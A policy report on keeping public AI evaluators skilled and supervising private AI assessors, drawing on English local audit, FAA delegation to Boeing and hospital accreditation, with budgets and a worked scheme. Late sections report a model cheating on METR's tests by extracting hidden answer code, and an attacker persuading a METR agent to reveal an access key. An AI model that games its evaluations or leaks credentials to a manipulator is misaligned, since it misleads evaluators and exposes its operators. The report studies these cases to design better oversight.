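Accreditors never had the chance to repeat the state agencies' surveys. When commenters complained that the states were inconsistent and asked CMS to deal with that first, CMS replied that it remained committed to consistency among them. CMS does check state inspectors of nursing homes, which private accreditors cannot approve for Medicare. Federal law requires it to survey a sample equal to at least 5% of the homes each state has inspected. So a regulator can check public inspectors in the same way as private ones if the law requires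 it.

An AI law should also require checks on the public evaluator's work. The public evaluator could receive the same planted models as the private assessors, and the regulator could publish its score next to theirs. A private assessor with security clearance could repeat some of the public evaluator's tests. Without these checks, nobody could tell whether a government that moves the most serious tests from private assessors to the public evaluator has given them to a better tester. Because a poor score would embarrass a ministry, the regulator should also report the scores to the legislature.

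If one public body both assessed models and supervised the private assessors, the two jobs could share the few people able to do either. Supervisors who regularly test models will also know which shortcuts to look for. But England's Building Safety Regulator found that urgent decisions on individual buildings left it too little time for oversight. A combined body would also judge its own work. If developers could choose between its evaluators and private ones, it would have a reason to find fault with its competitors, and even honest criticism of them would look self-interested.

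Separate bodies avoid this, provided the supervisor keeps enough technical skill. It could have a small team that plants defects, regrades answers and observes assessments, but never carries out an assessment that counts towards a developer's legal duties. Evaluators and assessors could join this team for a year or two at a time, as long as they did not review their former employer.

Assessors also need a way to challenge the supervisor. One accreditor told CMS that observers in the pilot had marked it down for not using the methods they personally preferred. CMS lets accreditors ask for a second review of such scores. But under the new rule, CMS makes the final decision when observers and accreditors disagree about a hospital, and its usual appeals process does not apply. Such disputes will be more common in AI, where experts often disagree about method. An outside panel should hear them,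 and the public evaluator's complaints, on the same terms.

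## Keeping public evaluators able to do the work

A government that licenses private assessors still needs staff who can assess AI systems themselves. Without them, it cannot tell a good technical report from a bad one or step in when an assessor fails. These staff tend to leave as private assessment grows, often even though no one decided to cut back public evaluation.

### How a public body loses its skill

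A public body usually starts losing experienced staff because private assessors can pay more than a ministry, and it replaces them with beginners. If 10% of a team leaves each year and beginners replace them, about 73% of the team will eventually have at least three years' experience. If 25% leave each year, only about 42% will. These figures understate the real loss because they assume that everyone is equally likely to leave, when in practice the best people get the best offers.

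The public body's mix of work also changes. Private assessors take the routine jobs that pay, leaving it with the disputes, the abandoned cases and the oversight that earns no fee, as English councils' building control teams have found. Its income falls while its average case gets harder. Its staff also see fewer ordinary cases, and they need that experience to recognise unusual ones.

The public body may eventually stop hiring specialists. Stein and colleagues found that a public body overseeing a private audit market can get by with more generalist staff, who check auditors and procedures and leave the technology to others. That saves money and works well enough where the methods are settled, but in AI they are not. A generalist who reads that a model "showed no significant capability" cannot tell whether the test was any good.

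### English local audit, 1983 to 2026

England had a mixed system for auditing its councils, police forces and other local bodies for almost 30 years. The Audit Commission, set up in 1983, appointed the auditors, and its own staff did about 70% of the audits while private firms did the rest (Murphy and Lakoma, 2025, *What is happening to Local Public Audit in England?*). In 2011 the Commission had 900 in-house auditors, and five firms shared the other 30% of the work (Russell, 2011).

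The coalition government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the Commission, citing its cost and the burden it placed on councils. In March 2012 the Commission chose four firms to take over the in-house practice's work, worth £90 million a year. The UK government's *£250 million savings for local public bodies expected from Audit Commission outsourcing* predicted that fees would fall by about 40%. The auditors were to move to the firms on 31 October, less than eight months after the firms were chosen.

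Marcine Waterman, the Audit Commission's incoming controller, expected it to shrink from more than 2,000 staff to around 70. In *Back to a smaller future for local audit*, Waterman (2012) wrote, "An immense pool of talent is trickling away." Councils had told the Commission they feared auditors would spend less time on each audit at the new fees. Waterman answered that quality had been a core test when the Commission chose the firms, and that it would keep monitoring them. But the Commission closed in 2015, and its duties went to several organisations, none of which had staff auditing councils.

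Councils then began to publish their audited accounts late:

| Accounts for | Published on time | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 and 2015/16 | 97% | Private firms already did all the audits |
| 2016/17 | 95% | |
| 2017/18 | 87% | The deadline moved from the end of September to the end of July |
| 2018/19 | 57% | The system that replaced the Commission took full effect |
| 2019/20 | 45% | The pandemic began |
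| 2020/21 | 9% | The accounting regulator imposed its first fine over a local audit, in January 2022 |
| 2021/22 | 12% | |
| 2022/23 | 1% | The backlog peaked at 918 sets of accounts in September 2023 |

### How much of the backlog came from outsourcing

Nearly four years after the public auditors left, 97% of local bodies still published on time, which suggests that their departure alone did not cause the later delays. The earlier deadline explains some of the first fall in on-time publication, but not the later falls. The deadline for 2022/23 was back at the end of September, and almost every body missed it.

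The National Audit Office (2023), which audits central government, listed several other causes. The pandemic had worsened existing problems, including a shortage of experienced staff in council finance teams and audit firms, a career that attracted few people, and extra work to meet higher quality standards. A former district auditor wrote in The MJ that the regulator's fine had also changed how auditors behaved. A firm that fears a penalty will check more, and councils' accounts had become harder to check. In July 2026, the National Audit Office's *MHCLG advances devolution plans with expansion of Strategic Authorities* still cited a lack of capacity and increasingly complex accounts as causes.

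Some of these causes may come from outsourcing. For example, low fees gave firms little reason to train people for council work. By January 2023 councils faced an average fee increase of 150%, according to Conrad (2023). If nothing else had changed, an audit whose fee fell from £100,000 to £60,000 in 2012 would then cost £150,000, which makes the original saving look much smaller.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept public audit bodies. The UK government's *Local audit reform* (2025) reports that people who answered a government consultation said this had spared the three countries England's delays. That is suggestive, but those countries also have far fewer councils and their own rules, and nobody has worked out what share of the English backlog each cause produced. Closing England's public audit practice probably didn't start the backlog, but it left the government with no auditors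 of its own to send in once private firms fell behind.

### The new Local Audit Office

The government cleared the old backlog by setting deadlines, known as backstops. Auditors who could not finish in time generally issued a disclaimed opinion, meaning they could not say whether the accounts were right. A minister told the UK Parliament that by the backstop of 27 February 2026, over 91% of local bodies had published their 2024/25 accounts, but about 45% had received a disclaimed opinion. ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026) reports 188 disclaimed opinions, or 41% of bodies. The two percentages may use different totals. PSAA's *February 2026 audit opinion data* (2026) covers 457 bodies, 36 of which had no opinion yet, and 188 is 45% of the remaining 421.

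Local accounts now mostly arrive on time, but many carry no assurance. In June 2026 the National Audit Office declined for the third year running to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole public sector, partly because of these gaps in assurance (Eichler, 2026, *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps*). The same month, Bill Butler, who chairs the new Local Audit Office, told MPs that local audit had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*).

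The law creating the Office received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the Office launched at the start of December. *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026) reports that it will appoint and oversee auditors and set their standards, taking on its full duties in stages until April 2027. The staff who now manage the private firms' contracts expect to join it by then, according to PSAA's *May 2026 update* (2026).

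However, England still has no public auditors for its councils. The law lets the Office carry out audits itself, set up a company or work with a firm. The UK government's *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025) postponed that choice until after the Office was running, and records that the private firms' contracts now last until 2030. The government has promised some public provision without saying how much. Murphy and Lakoma describe 20–25% of the market as its initial objective, but the government's document gives that range only as the most common suggestion from consultation respondents, whose answers ran from 5% to 100%.

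Ministers closed the public practice within a year. Fourteen years later their successors have an office, a legal power and a plan to recruit.

### Delegation in American aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for decades it has let manufacturers' engineers do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they dealt with it directly. A 2005 rule created Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company picks and manages the engineers in an approved unit. Boeing received this authority in 2009.

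A manufacturer divides a new design into certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft or its systems. The FAA decides which plans to keep and which to delegate. For a delegated plan, the company's unit reviews the tests and decides whether the design meets the rules. The FAA then approves the design as a whole. Every aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can delegate issuing those too.

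This arrangement is weaker than private assessment because the checker works for the company being checked. But it raises the same question of whether the public agency, here the FAA, knew enough to decide what to delegate.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 by November 2016. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know.

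A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500. Stein and colleagues put the FAA's staff for this kind of work at 1,800, so a large regulator can still have too few people where it needs them most.

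The House transportation committee's final report in September 2020 added that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents from the unit said they had perceived undue pressure.

Other evidence suggests that delegation was not the main fault. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should be improved rather than dismantled. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and better-staffed regulators get deceived too. Still, an engineer who had tested the software would have been harder to mislead than one who had read a summary of it.

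Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve the individual members of large manufacturers' units, and a company that interferes with their work can face penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical systems. In the same law, Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to hire and keep specialists, acknowledging that the FAA could do little with its new powers without staff to use them.

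In November 2019 the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of that authority, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement is a good model for a regulator of AI assessors because it keeps the public inspectors in practice and lets them compare their findings with Boeing's.

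The FAA could go back to issuing the certificates itself because it still had inspectors who knew how. The English government could not have done the same with council audits.

### Public AI evaluators today

The public bodies that evaluate AI differ greatly in size, and their headcounts are harder to find than their budgets:

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025, by its own account | About £66 million a year |
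| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | No reliable public figure; its budget would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing | $10 million a year |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, according to the European Commission, including lawyers, economists and policy staff | A reported €46.5 million to set it up in 2024 |

The EU figure overstates the office's capacity for evaluation, since many of its staff write guidance or support European AI companies. The British institute has the most testers, although it has no regulatory duties that would also need staff.

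Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU would need hundreds of staff for AI audits. They took the number of public staff in each of several American audit regimes and scaled it to the size of the US generative AI industry, then about $25 billion a year:

| Regime | Public staff | Scaled to AI's size in 2024 | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
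| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

The number of staff needed therefore depends mostly on which industry AI resembles. If frontier models are about as dangerous as misleading financial accounts, 30 people could be enough, and the US centre may already be big enough. Stein and colleagues estimate hundreds because they expect the risks to be severe and poorly understood and the market to stay concentrated. In their comparison of industries, public bodies do more of the auditing themselves under those conditions.

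The scaling is the weak point, and Stein and colleagues call the result a first, simplistic estimate. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits. If AI revenue tripled while the same five companies built the leading models, the estimate in the aviation row would rise to at least 1,800 people, even though there would be hardly any more models to test. The nuclear row multiplies a team of 40 by more than 30, so an error of one person in the original count changes the estimate by more than 30 people.

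Counting the work directly gives a steadier estimate. At Stein and colleagues' upper figure of a dozen people per threat, testing one model for four threats would take 48 people, and testing three models at once would take 144. Adding people to build tests, protect secrets and supervise private assessors would bring the total to perhaps 200. By that estimate, Britain has roughly half the staff it needs, and the United States falls far short.

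### Money and pay

A public evaluator funded by fees for its own assessments will shrink whenever developers or officials send work elsewhere. A levy on every large developer, regardless of who assesses it, avoids this. If the evaluator has 200 staff who cost $300,000 each per year, it needs $60 million a year, or $12 million from each of five developers. That is about 0.4% of average annual spending for a company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion over three years.

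The law should reserve the levy for evaluation and supervision, and set it for several years at a time so that a ministry cannot cut it after an unwelcome report. It should also specify what happens to any surplus. The British government is having to consult on what to do with any surplus held by the company that manages local audit contracts, according to MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026). Some tax funding should remain, because a body that depends wholly on payments from five companies could start to worry about those companies' financial health.

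Money helps only if the evaluator can spend it on pay. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government pay technical experts above the normal civil-service scale, but the bill as introduced has no such clause. Raising the pay of 50 testers by $150,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, three-quarters of the US centre's current budget. Even then, developers could outbid the centre. It should aim to match the pay at private assessors, since they are the employers most likely to want people who like testing models.

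Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' training in return for years of public service, as American intelligence agencies do to compete with private employers. They also want stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step toward working for a developer. But scholarships will supply junior staff, and a public evaluator is more likely to run short of people with five years' experience.

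### Secondments with waiting periods

Secondments are a quicker way to get experienced people. A private assessor or a university could lend a specialist to the public evaluator for a year or two, and the evaluator could send its own staff there to learn new methods. Stein and colleagues also suggest keeping a pool of approved outside experts under standing agreements, so the public evaluator can call them in when several models need evaluating at once.

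The danger in seconding experts to a public evaluator is that they may judge a past or future employer. They could be required to wait two years before assessing a company they have worked for, which would match the new rule for American hospital surveyors. They should also have to wait, say, a year before joining a developer whose model they have just tested. The evaluator should pay them during this second wait if it stops them from working, or few will accept a secondment.

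Waiting periods that bar staff from assessing a recent employer cause more difficulty in a small field. Suppose ten people on a 20-person team have worked for one of five developers within a two-year waiting period. If two came from each developer, each developer's assessment loses two people. If all ten came from the same developer, that developer's assessment loses half the team. The evaluator should therefore track which developers its recruits come from as well as how many recruits it has.

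Developers' staff should help build shared testing tools, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, and stay out of judging the results.

### A minimum share of the work

Public evaluators need to carry out real assessments to keep their skills. Respondents to the consultation on English audit had a useful debate about how many. Some feared that giving the public sector a large share of the work would drive private firms away, while others thought a very small share would be poor value, presumably because a few audits cannot support a proper team. One sensible suggestion was to review the share every five years, when contracts come up for renewal, which would let firms plan.

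A percentage works better for hundreds of councils than for a handful of AI developers. If there are ten full assessments a year, 20% is only two, and the public evaluator might spend both on biology and lose the ability to test for cyberattack skills. An AI law could instead require at least one complete public assessment a year in each main area of risk. Some of these should be routine cases chosen at random, because an evaluator that sees only the most worrying models will have nothing to compare them with.

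A public practice also needs someone to inspect it. If the Local Audit Office audits councils itself, the part of the law titled *Providers of audit services* requires it to have independent people monitor its practice and to send their reports to the minister.

### Paying for the last resort

A duty to take over abandoned assessments does little good if every public tester is already busy. Suppose three private assessors each have an independent 10% chance of closing, losing their licence or withdrawing in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 27%, and a third of the developers would then need a new assessor at once. This is likely enough that it should be planned for rather than handled as an emergency, but it would happen too rarely to justify keeping a team idle.

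The government could fund 12 more testers than the evaluator's normal work requires, which would cost about $3.6 million a year on the earlier assumptions. They would stay in practice by repeating other assessors' work, and could move within days when someone needs urgent help. The repeat checks would pause while they were away, which is a tolerable loss.

The levy should pay for this team permanently, because money from a charge on the stranded developer would arrive after the testers were needed. Each private assessor should have to keep its files in a form that another team can use, and hand them over as soon as it withdraws. Otherwise the public evaluator would have to start the assessment again, and 12 people could not do that for two developers at once.

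Finally, the public evaluator's duty to take over assessments needs a limit. If private assessors can drop any client without penalty, they will drop the difficult ones, and the public evaluator will become the regular assessor for every developer they don't want. An assessor that withdraws without good reason should pay for the takeover, and the regulator should try to assign another private assessor before the public evaluator takes over.

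## A worked scheme for the largest AI developers

This scheme is for a hypothetical country with six very large AI developers, a public evaluator, a separate supervising regulator and three private assessors with no ties to one another. The law requires an assessment of each developer every six months, which makes 12 assessments a year in total. That pace looks achievable. METR assessed four developers in February and March 2026, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October.

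### The design and its side effects

The public evaluator runs the weapons tests, which are secret, and private assessors do everything else. The regulator assigns each private assessor two developers for three years. A common fund, financed by a levy on the six developers, pays the assessors a fixed fee. Public and private assessors have the same access, reporting deadlines and liability cap. The public evaluator repeats three of the 12 private assessments each year, and 30 of its staff form a last-resort team that takes over if a private assessor drops out. Any assessor can pause a release for 72 hours, but only a minister can stop one.

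If each developer paid its assessor directly, it would supply half of that assessor's income from the scheme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that other fields typically treat receiving 10% or 15% of income from a single client as a threat to independence. The common fund avoids this dependence on developers but gives the regulator control of all the income from the scheme, so an assessor might hesitate to criticise the regulator or the public evaluator. Three-year assignments reduce this risk because the regulator cannot quickly punish a critic.

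A fixed fee lets an assessor keep whatever it saves by running shorter tests. The savings could be large, but shorter tests could also seriously understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt, the newest models could usually finish hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could usually finish tasks that take a person about 14 hours. The fund should therefore pay for computing separately, at cost, and the regulator should set a minimum amount of computing for each test.

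The three-year assignments should start in different years, so that two developers change assessor each year. Each new assessor reads its predecessor's files, which gives the regulator an extra check at almost no expense. With three assessors, a developer would go six years before having the same one again, compared with three years if there were only two.

### The budget

Every input in the first version of the budget is an assumption. The last column replaces the assumed cost of an employee with a researched figure.

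| Item | Assumption | Cost | Cost with revised staff figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private assessments | 12 a year at $5 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Public repeat checks | 3 a year at $5 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Supervising regulator | 40 staff at $300,000 | $12 million | $14 million |
| Last-resort team | 30 staff at $300,000 | $9 million | $10.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$96 million** | **$99.5 million** |
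| **Per developer** | | **$16 million** | **$16.6 million** |

The revised figure comes from the think tank IFP, which put the full cost of a technical employee at the US centre, then called CAISI, at about $350,000 a year. That estimate is based on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale, so people who could work for a developer might cost more.

The price of an assessment is much less certain. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months. An audit lasting several months, in which the auditors reproduce some of the company's tests and read its internal records, might cost $1 million or more. Continuous auditing could cost several million dollars a year, but Brundage and colleagues doubt it is feasible yet. These are estimates rather than prices anyone has paid. At $1 million per assessment, the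 whole scheme would cost $39.5 million a year.

The $5 million assumption is deliberately generous. A team of 15 working for half a year would cost about $2.6 million at IFP's rate, leaving $2.4 million for computing, security, outside experts and higher private salaries. Computing alone can use much of that. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was planned for two days but took six, and it used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

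The total counts about $8 million of staff time twice, because the last-resort team would also do the three repeat checks. The regulator should keep that money in reserve to pay for temporary checkers when the team has to take over an assessment.

The secret weapons tests cost extra, and taxes should pay for them so that the public evaluator doesn't depend entirely on six companies for funding. IFP estimates that the US centre would need $13.7 million a year to monitor AI and run evaluations, and $84 million for all its duties.

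A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold of $10 billion over 36 months spends about $3.3 billion a year. Its $16.6 million share would be 0.5% of that. Public funding may be harder to get. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US centre, set out a plan to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Even the higher amount would only just cover this scheme's regulator and last-resort team. FedScoop reported that Rep. Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year.

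Staff are harder to find than money. If each private assessor needs 15 people per developer, the scheme needs 90 private and 70 public staff. The total of 160 is more than three times METR's full-time staff.

### If assessments cost more or only two assessors qualify

Computing costs could easily make assessments more expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that running one test suite for AI agents cost $13 on average, while another would have cost an estimated $20,000 with an expensive model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the overall cost of such testing is rising even though the price of using a model of a given ability is falling.

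Suppose computing accounts for $500,000 of a $5 million assessment. If the assessor raised its limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and every attempt reached the new limit, computing would cost $10 million and the assessment $14.5 million, nearly three times as much. Many attempts would finish sooner, so this is close to a worst case.

If only two private assessors qualified, each would assess three developers. The last-resort team would need 45 people to replace either assessor. The regulator should also double the repeat checks to six a year, because it would be reluctant to suspend an assessor that does half the work and would need good evidence to do so.

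| Case | Total per year | Per developer | Share of $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three assessors, $5 million per assessment | $99.5 million | $16.6 million | 0.5% |
| Three assessors, $15 million per assessment | $249.5 million | $41.6 million | 1.2% |
| Two assessors, $5 million per assessment | $119.8 million | $20 million | 0.6% |
| Two assessors, $15 million per assessment | $299.8 million | $50 million | 1.5% |

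A company of this size could afford any of these costs. Losing the third assessor adds only $20 million to the total, but it does more damage than the higher prices because each remaining assessor becomes very hard to discipline.

### A timetable with conditions

The country cannot start by assigning assessors, because it has not yet tested any. It should enter each stage only after meeting the condition for leaving the previous one. The months given are the earliest realistic dates.

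| Stage | Starts | What changes | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Month 0 | Private assessors and the public evaluator register and use the same report form | The regulator has hired 20 of its 40 staff and tried out its entry test |
| License | Month 9 | Developers must use a licensed assessor but can still choose which | Three unrelated assessors can each serve two developers, and all 30 last-resort staff are in post |
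| Assign | Month 21 | The regulator assigns assessors and the fund pays them, but developers can state a preference | The public evaluator has repeated one assessment at each developer and practised a takeover |
| Remove choice | Month 45 | Developers can object to an assessor only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest | None, but an outside reviewer reports every year |

The last-resort team has to be ready before assignment begins, because once the regulator chooses assessors, a developer left without one can fairly blame the state. Before then, developers choose their own assessors, and finding a replacement is mostly their responsibility. The assignment stage lasts two years because covering six developers at three repeat checks a year takes that long.

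Conditions also give developers a way to delay the scheme. A developer that wanted to keep choosing its own assessor could hire away the third assessor's best staff so that the country never has three qualified assessors. The law should therefore set a final date. If only two assessors have qualified by month 33, assignment should begin anyway, with the larger last-resort team and six repeat checks a year.

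### One assessment from assignment to publication

In week 1, the regulator checks private assessor B for financial ties and assigns it to developer A. During the next two weeks, B reads the last assessor's files and gives the regulator a plan that lists its tests, how it will score them and its computing limits. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording such decisions before anyone knows the results, because an assessor could otherwise pick the scoring rule that gives the most convenient answer.

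B tests the model, checks records and interviews staff from week 4 to week 11. Meanwhile, the public evaluator runs the secret tests on weapons on the same version of the model and tells B only whether the model passed. If A retrains the model in week 9, B repeats the tests that the change could affect and reports on both versions, so that A cannot escape a bad result by updating the model.

In week 12, B sends its draft to A and the regulator at the same time. A has a week to correct factual errors and request redactions, and its comments go into the file. The regulator decides which redactions to allow, and B marks each one. METR did not mark every redaction in its first 2026 report.

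The regulator also decides by lot in week 12 whether to order a repeat check. The public team has to start before B's report comes out, so that it doesn't already know what B found. A must keep the tested version of the model available until the team finishes.

B signs the report in week 14. Corrections and publication would then take up to 30 days under the FRONTIER Act's deadlines, so the public can read the report in week 18, eight weeks before the next assessment starts. METR's first exercise was a little faster, though it had no legal deadlines for corrections. According to the links in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR collected evidence for four weeks from 16 February and published on 19 May, 13 weeks after it began.

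### When the assessor loses its licence midway

Even a respected assessor can have a serious security failure. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had persuaded one of its AI agents to reveal an access key, then used the key for three weeks to get about $600,000 worth of usage on publicly available models. METR missed this partly because its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages.

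Suppose B discovers a similar intrusion at the end of week 7. The regulator suspends B's access to both of its developers that day and takes a copy of B's files. Investigators find that B had ignored the security rules, and the regulator revokes B's licence. If B had followed the rules, it might have returned within weeks.

The regulator first asks the other two private assessors to take over, but each already has two developers and no spare staff. The last-resort team therefore splits into two groups of 15. The group assigned to A rescores a sample of B's test results to find out how much of B's work it can trust. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their methods and evidence well enough for another auditor to reproduce the results, and such records are most valuable in a takeover.

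B had finished four of its eight weeks of testing. If the public team can keep two weeks' worth of that work and needs two weeks to settle in, it finishes testing in week 15 instead of week 11, and the report comes out in week 22. If it has to discard everything, the report comes out in week 24, just before the next assessment is due.

A can keep running the models that its last report covered, but it cannot release a new one until the team has tested it for the most serious dangers. The limit on new releases gives A a reason to help with the handover. Because A's current models can keep running, the regulator can suspend B without shutting down A's existing business, which makes the threat of suspension more believable.

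During the takeover, the public team must stop its repeat checks of the other two private assessors, just when losing another assessor would do the regulator the most harm. The $8 million reserve should pay for temporary checkers, and the regulator's own staff should continue to regrade samples.

The other assessors would each take on a third developer at the next assessment if they could hire enough people, many of whom would probably come from B. The regulator should let B's staff move unless they were personally responsible for the failure, since the field is too small to lose them.

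If an intruder got into the public evaluator's systems instead, the regulator should suspend the evaluator's access just as quickly. A private assessor with security clearance would then have to run the weapons tests, so at least one assessor should be cleared in advance.

### When public and private tests disagree

Suppose B reports that A's model can handle software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. Eight weeks later, the public team repeats the check and gets a figure above 270 hours. Both could have done careful work, even though the gap makes one of them look incompetent.

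METR (2026) got three very different estimates from a single set of tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measure of the model's ability.

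Different units can also cause confusion. When AISI and the private company Irregular ran similar hacking tests, AISI limited the number of tokens the model could use, while Irregular limited the number of turns it could take. Both found that models succeeded more often with higher limits, but nobody could compare the two sets of scores directly.

Government testers have published a workable way to settle such differences. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model a set of school maths problems in late 2024. Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three institutes shared their code and logs and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software read the answers and how long it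 let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The regulator should require the same procedure when public and private assessors disagree. Both teams hand over their code, settings and logs within two days. A member of the regulator's staff who worked on neither test leads the review and checks the likely causes in order:

1. Both teams tested the same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off.
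2. They allowed it the same amount of computing and the same tools.
3. They scored cheating and partial answers in the same way.
4. The test itself worked.
5. They made enough attempts for the difference to be more than chance.

The fourth cause is a fault in the test itself. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, searched the records of hacking tests for signs of faults such as missing files. These signs appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the models the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A model can work around some faults, so the test didn't necessarily cause all of these failures.

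If the review finds no error, each team reruns a sample of the other's tasks. The regulator then publishes both results with an explanation. It should never average them, because neither test supports the average of 11 and 270 hours, which is about 140.

In A's case, the reviewers find that B counted cheating as failure and the public team counted it as success. Both results are useful, because B's is closer to what the model can do without cheating and the public team's shows how often it gets the required result by breaking the rules. The assessors' common methods should require both results from then on.

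Until the review ends, A can continue its existing service but cannot release the model more widely or weaken its safeguards. This gives temporary priority to the more worrying result, so the law should limit the review to 21 days. Otherwise a public evaluator could hold up a product indefinitely with one alarming result. If the teams still disagree after 21 days, the minister decides whether to restrict the model and publishes the reasons.

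The regulator should record an error against private assessor B only if the review finds one. If every disagreement with the public team counted against a private assessor, the assessors would soon copy the public team's methods, and the repeat checks would stop finding anything.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

The national audit office should check the scheme each year and publish its findings. The thresholds here are suggestions, and each sign can have an innocent cause.

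| Warning sign | What the reviewer checks | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Developers switch assessors, or object to them, after adverse reports | The dates of reports, switches and objections. Two cases a year among six developers deserve an investigation | The assessor lacked a skill it needed |
| Fees fall, or assessors spend less time on each assessment | Payments, staff hours and computing used | Better software has made testing cheaper |
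| Assessors report no adverse findings | The number of clean reports in a row. If a tenth of assessments should find a serious defect, 12 clean reports have a 28% chance of occurring, but 24 have only 8% | Developers have improved, which tests with planted defects can help confirm |
| Public posts stay vacant | Whether more than 10 of the 70 posts have been empty for six months | The body has just expanded |
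| The last-resort team rarely does repeat checks | How many weeks it spent on takeovers, and whether temporary staff filled in | One assessor closed unexpectedly |
| Redactions increase | The number per report, and how many requests the regulator refused | New tests involve more sensitive information |
| Reviews of conflicting tests always favour the same side | The cause that each review found | One side's methods are better |
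| Assessors' staff take jobs with developers they assessed | Job moves within two years, and the reports those people worked on | There are few other employers in the field |
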